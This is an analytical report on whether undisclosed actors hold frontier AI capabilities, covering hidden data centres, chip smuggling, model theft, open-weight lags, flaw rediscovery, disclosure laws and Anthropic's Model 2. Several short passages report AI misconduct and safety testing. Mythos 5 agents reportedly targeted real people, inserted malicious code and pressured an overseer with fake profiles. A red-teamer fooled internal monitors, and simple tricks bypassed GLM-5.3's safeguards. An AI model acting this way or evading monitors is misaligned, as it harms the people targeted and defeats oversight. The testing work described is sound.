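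Overhead images are much better for checking what companies say about a known site than for finding an unknown one. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Outsiders also knew the location of xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, so they were able to find 35 gas turbines there in aerial photographs from spring 2025, although xAI had sought permission for only 15.

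Koopmanschap and Barten don't think observers can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 would have 9 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. The public evidence is therefore good enough to rule out a hidden site the size of Colossus 2, but not one a tenth of that size, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in five months.

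Several smaller sites might also work together. Clark (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train a model across distant data centres with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them, and warned that much AI policy assumes watching the big sites is enough. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, so the warning is still mostly about the future. Training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, and no one could organise that in secret.

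### Smuggled and diverted chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chips smuggled into China are the best-studied example of hidden computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

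Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate at each stage. For the first, it added up the chips in cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that total comes from allegations about servers made by Supermicro and about Megaspeed's missing chips. Epoch AI then discounted the total for allegations that may be false or overstated and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000.

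The answer depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming all the allegations are true, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had caught 80 per cent of the trade, and 2.8 million if they had caught 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25 per cent, based partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier given a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. But Epoch AI took part of its method and some of its assumptions from CNAS, so the agreement adds little support for either estimate.

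Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips couldn't train a frontier model, but the contracts show that even small illicit purchases can leave a paper trail.

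The evidence suggests many small purchases rather than one hidden cluster of 660,000 chips. Reporters found scores of sellers, and one described typical orders of 200 or 300. But if a single buyer had gathered a tenth of the total, it would have 66,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say observers can't exclude. For comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

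In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before an agreement with the United States, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million.

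The top of this range is below the 3 per cent that smugglers have probably moved already, but those chips went to many buyers over two years. The scenario's estimate is for one secret project and assumes that the United States is competently enforcing much stricter controls. Without those controls, a government could presumably divert more. "Unambiguous" evidence is also a demanding standard, and American officials might have strong suspicions well before they had it. Members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They say they remain substantially uncertain and that further research could improve the analysis a good deal.

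### Money and people

Computing power on this scale is expensive enough to exclude most actors. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion. A site as efficient as Colossus 2 would cost a little over $3 billion with 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about $320 million with 10,000. A criminal gang is very unlikely to have $3 billion, but a medium-sized state could afford it.

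States can also spend such sums without telling the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) revealed in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the chips that US spy agencies needed to use the latest models fully. At Epoch AI's prices, that would buy roughly 300,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the money also had to cover buildings. The report confirms that a budget large enough for a frontier project can be secret, at least until officials talk. It is also evidence against the agencies having secretly trained a frontier model of their own by then, since an organisation with enough computing power to do that wouldn't have needed to catch up.

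A frontier project also needs experienced people, because some of the knowledge of how to train a large model has never been written down. Few people have that experience, and many of them are well known, so observers can watch where they work. If several leave their jobs and stop publishing at the same time, that is suspicious, as the missing uranium papers were. But a state can train researchers whom nobody abroad has heard of, and it can recruit others. Smaller projects also need fewer people, so this evidence is weakest for the small sites that satellites miss. A lack of known experts makes a hidden project less likely but does not rule it out.

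### Getting the capability without the computers

An actor that can't train a frontier model may still be able to steal, copy or rent one. Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University discussed all three in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission on 30 April 2026.

A thief who copies a model's weights, or parameters, gets the result of the training without paying for it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but a few servers are enough for one copy. Lohn argued that China had limited reasons to steal AI until Mythos Preview. The model offered an advantage in hacking, its developer held a list of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, and China couldn't try the model without stealing it. The last motive weakened in June, when Anthropic began selling a model of the same class. It would return if a company kept a stronger model to itself, so withholding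 a model for safety also makes it more attractive to thieves.

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can take much less computing power and research than building the original did. Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing it. Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid the practice. Epoch AI could estimate smuggling partly from indictments, but indictments will probably provide less evidence of distillation, because prosecutors are unlikely to bring many cases over something that may be legal.

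Distillation requires access to the original model, so an outsider can't easily use it to match an unreleased model. The outsider normally has to wait for a release or for a customer willing to share access.

An actor can rent chips from a cloud company and train its own model. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to do this, subject to some restrictions and sanctions checks. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because they never enter China. An actor can also pay to use someone else's model. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models in a series of real intrusions. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many of them.

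Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. On Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If efficiency triples every year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be 2.1 years behind. Efficiency would have to rise a hundredfold a year to explain the half-year gap by itself. The comparison is crude, because a country's total is not the size of its largest training run and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Distillation, published research and rented chips probably also account for some of the difference. Still, an observer who had used computing power to predict when Chinese developers would reach a given level would have predicted much too late a date.

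Lohn also warned against assuming that China wants what American companies want. In his view, US developers are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to spread models that are cheap and good enough. China's government has discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington allows it to buy. If he is right, a secret Chinese attempt to overtake the frontier is less likely than one would guess from counting chips alone. However, a government's public industrial policy is a poor guide to what its intelligence services are doing.

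### Signs of a hidden project

Investigators have made most discoveries by comparing two records that should agree, such as Malaysian exports and Chinese imports, or the chips in Megaspeed's racks and its purchases. Other signs include a building with heavy cooling and its own substation but no known user, a large electricity demand that stays constant day and night, restricted chips in a contract for something else, and well-known researchers who stop appearing in public. Employees and officials also sometimes disclose what they know.

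Each of these has innocent explanations. Cryptocurrency miners also run large halls of computers around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 such sites in the United States. Smelters and chemical plants have steady electricity demand too.

Because hidden projects are rare, a single sign of one is usually a false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Suppose there are 1,000 and one houses a hidden frontier project. If a sign appears at 80 per cent of hidden projects and 5 per cent of ordinary data centres, a site that shows it has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being the hidden one. With two independent signs of this kind the chance is 20 per cent, and with three it is 80 per cent. But heavy cooling and high electricity use nearly always occur together, so they count as little more than one sign. An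 unexplained gap in the owner's chip records would add separate evidence.

### How well nuclear monitoring has worked

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for secret facilities, and they have far more legal authority than anyone who monitors AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well this kind of monitoring has worked.

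Under the IAEA's original system, which dates from the 1970s, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. No state is known to have diverted a significant amount of material from a facility under these checks, but the system was poor at finding what states had not declared. Seven states are known to have sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four of them, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities under this system without the IAEA noticing. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. In the seventh state, North Korea, inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

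The original system caught one of seven. If that is a fair guide to its detection rate, a finding of nothing suspicious had a likelihood ratio of 6/7, or about 0.86, so it should have provided little reassurance. Other countries' intelligence services discovered some of the programmes, and some governments gave theirs up. None of the seven acquired a bomb while still in the treaty.

The near miss in Iraq persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. Since the late 1990s, states that accept an additional agreement have had to report more of their activities and let inspectors visit almost any location. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors sampled three undeclared Iranian sites and found uranium particles at all of them. This success is encouraging,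 but a system that misses half of all secret programmes would still have had an even chance of catching Iran's.

Tips from other governments led the IAEA to at least some of the three Iranian locations. The IAEA has no spies or spy satellites of its own, and Baker concludes that it depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. Public researchers who track data centres seldom get such help. Even with that help, the IAEA takes a long time to clear a country. In 2021 it was still assessing whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the stronger rules.

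Monitoring works best when the forbidden act produces a signal that can't be hidden. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But an organisation can run an AI model without producing any comparable signal, and a stolen copy of a model leaves no trace comparable to uranium dust.

The nuclear record could also look better than it is, because a programme that stayed secret would not appear in it. Baker doubts that there are many such programmes, because a state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has them. But two of the ten states that have acquired them, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce it. Actors have even less reason to announce a hacking capability than a nuclear weapon.

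## What releases and traces of use reveal about unseen holders

An actor that hides its computers may still release a model, report a software flaw or attack somebody. Releases show how quickly other developers catch up with a leader. Flaw reports and attacks sometimes reveal an ability that nobody has announced.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how fast capabilities spread by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general index of ability. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model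 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

The 93-day figure grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling online access to the model since 23 October, which cuts the gap to 52 days. The 93-day figure measures how old the best freely downloadable ability is, but the 52-day figure is better for judging how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic.

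The lag in cybersecurity is longer. On 16 October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The comparison uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points could easily be noise.

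Epoch AI's figure also includes time that passed after the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after the closed models it resembles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares release dates directly and reports a similar gap for the previous version, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated network attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

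Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the followers' models are. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, which the best closed models handled fairly well.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the holders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also put the model close to Mythos Preview. Since August, anyone with suitable hardware could therefore have had hacking ability close to that of the strongest models Anthropic and OpenAI had shown in April, so it makes sense to search for hidden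 holders only at levels above the best open-weight model.

### From release dates to attainment dates

Published lags compare release dates, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Correcting for how long each developer held its model before releasing it gives

attainment lag = release lag + leader's hold − follower's hold

Suppose the release lag is three months and the leader held its model for 1.5 months before releasing it. A follower that released its model immediately was 4.5 months behind. A follower that held its model for four months was only half a month behind, and was a hidden holder for those four months.

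If we use Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days instead of the three months, the same hold times put Moonshot between 3.6 months behind Anthropic and 0.4 months ahead. Moonshot has not said how long it held the model, but four months is probably too long. It planned to publish the weights of the weaker Kimi K3 at the end of July, and a four-month hold would mean it already had K3.1 Pro's ability in early July. A developer can choose to release its second-best model, but one that competes for users of open models has little reason to.

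For this calculation, the hold has to run until the release, which can be much later than the announcement. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5's score and came out 175 days later. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since 24 February. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 on this index, Anthropic had the ability 280 days before Ergo's release. The attainment lag would then be about nine months minus the time Amazon held Ergo, rather than the six months estimated from the release dates.

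An organisation that never releases a model has no release date, so the formula can't place it. The lags do show how long a well-funded developer takes to follow, which is a reasonable first guess for a secret project with similar resources. A project that builds on a published open-weight model would start from that model's level and need less time.

### Finding the same flaw twice

If an outsider reports a software flaw that Mythos Preview found but Anthropic has not yet published, the outsider must have some way of finding such flaws. This match is more specific evidence than a similar benchmark score.

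When people did most of the searching for software flaws, researchers measured how often different people found the same one. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. CyberScoop reported that other people had found and disclosed only 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, and 40 per cent after 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of 12.7 per cent across its whole dataset, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. More than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. That could mean that several people were looking in the same place at the same time, though people also have no reason to report a flaw once someone has fixed it.

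RAND's rate leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, and those are the finders who matter most here. Ablon, one of the researchers, warned that hostile states might have been secretly exploiting some of the flaws, so the true rate could have been much higher.

The best available test suggests that AI models mostly find different flaws from one another, even though their training is so similar. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same instructions and the same checks on the results. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models found 121 distinct potential flaws. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

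We can use those numbers to calculate the chance that one model repeats another's discovery. If each flaw is counted once for every model that found it, there were 100 + 40 + 3 = 143 finds. On average, the chance that a particular other model had also made a given find was 16 per cent. That is much higher than RAND's 90-day figure, but the comparison is loose because Echo's models were all searching the same code.

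A rival with a model as good as Mythos 5.1 would therefore miss most of the flaws that Mythos 5.1 finds, even in the same program. Its failure to report one particular flaw is almost no evidence that it lacks the ability. Failure to report any flaw on a long list would be stronger evidence. If the rival had an independent 16 per cent chance of finding each of 25 unpublished flaws, it would miss all of them only about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic and its partners could make such a comparison, since Project Glasswing has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But it would work only for a rival that searches the same software and reports what it finds, so it would not work for an attacker, who would not report anything.

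Some of Echo's findings may not be real flaws. Two models are less likely to share a false alarm than a true discovery, so their overlap on real flaws may be higher. Echo also sells security services and benefits from the message that one model isn't enough. A second vendor's report, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026), also found little overlap, with AI tools agreeing on 5 per cent of their findings.

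When two people report the same flaw, they may have used the same model. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl's development, gives this as the reason for duplicate reports about curl in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Two such reports may therefore show only that one developer has two customers.

A hint can also make a rediscovery look more impressive than it is, as in Fort's tests of small models. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested whether the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 could find a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The model picked out the right function in one of eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified the flaw in seven of eight when given only that function.

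When a second party finds the same flaw, the most useful check is to run public models on the same code. If they find the flaw within a few attempts, we learn nothing about hidden holders from the second discovery. If they fail after hundreds of attempts, the second finder probably had a better model, a very good human researcher or a leak. Rediscovering a flaw that Mythos Preview had found would have been striking in April 2026, but is much less so now that anyone can use GLM-5.3.

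### Estimating the number nobody has seen

Overlap between sources can also help estimate how many holders exist. Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release one batch, then catch a second and check what share of it is marked. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for two channels of information about AI holders, such as press leaks and security incidents. Suppose leaks reveal four holders and incidents reveal three, with two appearing in both. Incidents caught two of the four holders already known from leaks, so they seem to catch about half of all holders. If the three they caught are half, there are six in total:

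estimated total = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

The two channels together have revealed five holders, which leaves an estimated one unseen. The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If only one holder had appeared in both channels, the estimated total would have been 12 instead of six.

The method works better on Echo's flaws, because there are more of them and all three models searched the same code. Together the models found 121 flaws in the three projects. If each model had found about the same number, the overlap would imply a total of nearly 300. Unequal numbers would lower that estimate somewhat.

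But the calculation assumes that every holder has the same chance of appearing in a given channel, and hidden holders try hard not to appear in any. The method therefore estimates only how many holders could appear in these channels. Suppose ten more organisations have the capability and never leak or cause a recognisable incident. The counts would still be four, three and two, and the estimate would still be six, although the true number would be 16.

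Partial caution has a similar effect. Suppose there are 20 holders. Half are careless and have a 60 per cent chance of appearing in each channel, while the other half are careful and have a 5 per cent chance. On average, each channel reveals 6.5 holders and about 3.6 appear in both, nearly all of them careless. The estimate is then about 12 rather than 20. The large overlap makes the channels look thorough, but it arises because both mostly catch the same careless organisations. The same happens if a finding in one channel leads to a finding in the other, for example when a press story prompts investigators to look for an incident.

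The estimate can also be too high. Surveys of data centres identify organisations that train their own models, while reports of misuse are more likely to identify people who borrowed or stole one. Two such channels would hardly overlap even if both were nearly complete, so the formula would estimate many holders that don't exist. For hidden AI holders, capture–recapture is best used to show that a list is incomplete, and it can't confirm that one is complete.

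### How small chances add up

An observer can also estimate the chance for each candidate separately and then combine the estimates. If ten organisations each have an independent 5 per cent chance of secretly having reached some level, the chance of at least one hidden holder is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The chances are unlikely to be independent, because the candidates read the same research, can download the same open-weight models and compete for the same chips. If they would all succeed or all fail together, the chance of at least one holder would be only 5 per cent. At the other extreme, if no more than one of them could have the capability, perhaps because there was a single stolen copy, the chance would be 50 per cent. The expected number of holders is 0.5 in every case.

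A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the level is easy to reach once a developer knows a certain method, in which case each of the ten candidates has a 21 per cent chance of having reached it. Otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent per candidate, but the chance of at least one holder falls from 40 to 26 per cent, because holders now tend to occur together. If one candidate turns out to have the capability, the level was probably easy to reach, and the chance for each of the others rises from 5 to 18 per cent, whereas it would stay at 5 if the chances were independent.

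The total should also include unknown actors. If fifty unknown actors each had an independent 1 per cent chance of holding the capability, the chance that at least one held it would be 39 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be 5 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent for an actor they have never heard of, so any total that includes unknown actors depends mostly on a guess at that number.

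### When nobody sees an attack

Some holders reveal themselves by using their capabilities. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, lists several cases. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that AI had carried out almost all of a large espionage campaign. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Anthropic could see the first campaign because the attackers were using its models. It would not have seen the campaign if they had run an open-weight or stolen model on their own machines.

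A lack of attacks does not prove that nobody dangerous has the ability to carry them out, and the PHP flaws of October 2026 are a good test case. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to TNW's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many people expected a wave of attacks. Five days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

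So at least one attacker could exploit the flaws by 26 October, and without the decoys an observer might have thought nobody could. Fast repairs may explain some of the calm, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers may also have needed more time, or broken into sites whose owners didn't notice. Lambert (2026) guesses in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people were working behind the scenes to repair the internet. Several attackers could have had working exploits under any of these explanations.

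Visible activity was no better a guide. Thousands of programs that supposedly exploited the flaws appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But in a test ten hours after the disclosure, the most popular ones failed against a standard PHP server. Most had the same unusual defect, probably because their creators had asked similar AI models for help.

The PHP attacks also came after the fixes, and a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built exploits from the fixes in six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attack that follows a fix is therefore no evidence that the attacker can find new flaws. An attack before the fix is much better evidence, unless word of the flaw had already leaked, as happened with the PHP flaws (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*,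 2026).

A hidden capability leaves a recognisable trace only if the holder uses it against someone, the victim notices, and investigators recognise that the attacker had more than ordinary skills and tools. The less likely these steps are, the less the absence of a trace shows. For a criminal gang, an observer might put the chances of the three steps at 90, 80 and 50 per cent, which gives a 36 per cent chance of a recognisable trace. If the observer initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the gang had the capability, finding no trace would lower that estimate to about 22 per cent. For an intelligence agency, the chances might be 50, 20 and 30 per cent, which gives only a 3 per cent chance of a trace. Finding none would then lower an initial estimate of 30 per cent to about 29 per cent.

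Even criminals may have no use for new software flaws. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI for fraudulent emails, cloned websites and parts of their operations, but that he had seen no rise in the use of zero-days. His best guess is that criminals still earn enough money from flaws that are several years old. If so, a gang could have a model that can find new flaws and have no reason to use it for that purpose.

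Statistics on AI-discovered flaws don't settle whether attackers are secretly using AI to find flaws too. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of known AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But people usually learn that AI found a flaw because the discoverer announces it, and most who do are defenders. The figure therefore mostly covers defenders' discoveries and leaves out any flaws that criminals found with AI and used in secret.

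A careful holder can make its capability hard to infer from traces of use. It can run the model on its own computers, so that no AI company sees the requests, and exploit known security flaws wherever they are enough. It can save new ones for a few valuable targets, because each use gives the victim a chance to discover the flaw and have it repaired. If someone else publishes the same flaw, the holder can attack during the rush of attacks that follows, when its activity will look like everyone else's.

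## What testers, regulators, insiders and proofs can establish

A careful holder can hide a capability from outsiders, but its own staff know what it has. Developers also show some unreleased models to testers and report on others to regulators. How much the public learns from these people depends on what they are allowed to repeat. A holder can also choose to prove that it has something without revealing it.

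### What outside testers may say

AISI and its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. The developer decides which model to hand over and when, and the testers normally publish nothing until the developer has announced the model. If neither body has mentioned a model stronger than the public ones, that is almost no evidence against its existence, since they would be equally silent while testing it.

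Testers can be blunt in public, though. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, AISI disclosed on 4 August 2026 that AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. One agent reportedly tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

Private testers sometimes get deep access. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Someone with that access might well notice an unannounced model, but the researcher's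 job was to test the monitors, not to list Anthropic's models.

Outside reviewers of company documents also see more than the public does. METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of a report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, with access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document, allows such reviewers to publish their disagreements and any concerns about the company's conduct, but not confidential information such as a model's design, cost or size. A reviewer can therefore tell the public that the hidden passages support Anthropic's conclusion, but not what they contain.

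### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat models that are never released outside the company. It covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and AIREA, a bill in the US Congress.

| Rules | What a developer must disclose about internal models | What the regulator still lacks |
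|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | The test results behind the summaries |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; registration as a developer every two years | The test results, and a list of each developer's models |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | A high-level description of safety procedures; serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model, which are due only when it goes on the market |
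| AIREA (US bill) | Code, training data and parameters, if the regulator asks | A way of knowing whom to ask |

Both state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report only when it releases a model. Developers send their summaries of internal risks to officials in confidence. California officials could therefore know about every powerful internal model in the state, but the owners would still be hidden holders because the public would not know.

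The officials may also know less than the table suggests, because they get summaries and have no independent way to check them. A company must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither state law defines the word, so a developer could treat months of heavy use by one research team as ordinary development. European law is similarly ambiguous. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it counts a company's "own use" of a system as putting it into service. Using a model to help build its successor arguably fits both descriptions.

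Developers also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then adjusts and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to meet the company's own test for an update. The next quarterly summary might mention the result, but it would describe a system that was still changing.

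Under AIREA, regulators could demand a company's code and parameters, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth asking about. New York's register partly solves this problem by listing developers. Regulators in other industries get more information. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

Internal use of a model can produce some of the outside signals that a release does, although Kwon and Casper write that it produces none. Since they wrote, unreleased models have produced published mathematics, and people have leaked news of others. But a regulator can't rely on such publications or leaks.

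### The August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026 the public learned from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the company had a stronger model than any it had released. The report covered Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall but weaker in some areas. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both models heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

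The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so the company had held Model 2 for at least 30 days by the time it told anyone. It may have held the model for much longer, because it did not say publicly when it first had it.

How much stronger the model was depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz highlights two results in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 on that test, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but a lead of 12.5 is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own research and did not try to give it general skills.

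Anthropic had less confidence in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The report assessed three risks, and hacking was not among them, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The report is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had a model that was better at assisting research than any the public knew of, but poor evidence of whether it had one that was better at hacking.

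Anthropic may not have had to mention Model 2. Its policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if the company has decided that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or from acting against its developer's wishes, than the models in earlier reports. A model that does large-scale research entirely by itself automatically meets this test, but one only slightly stronger than Mythos 5 might not. The report also mentioned a Model 1, roughly level with the Mythos models, but readers don't know how many other unreleased models there are. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release.

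The system had already missed a more important model. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports on 24 February 2026, the same day it gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, and the public learned of that model from a leak. The current policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model significantly raises the risks. If that rule had applied and Anthropic had made the determination on the first day, the deadline would have been 26 March, the day Fortune reported the leak, and any later determination would have put the deadline after the leak was reported.

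GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. Even so, Model 2 very probably exists. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a model it wouldn't sell, and its policy requires it to show the full report to at least 200 employees, many of whom would know if a supposedly heavily used model didn't exist. They are less able to tell whether the report is complete, because a small team could have a model that most of them had never heard of.

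### Who falls outside these channels

All of these channels work best for companies that observers already watch. SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes most start-ups. New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state. European rules apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but a Chinese developer need not report a model it doesn't offer there. None of these laws would get a foreign intelligence agency or a thief to disclose a model.

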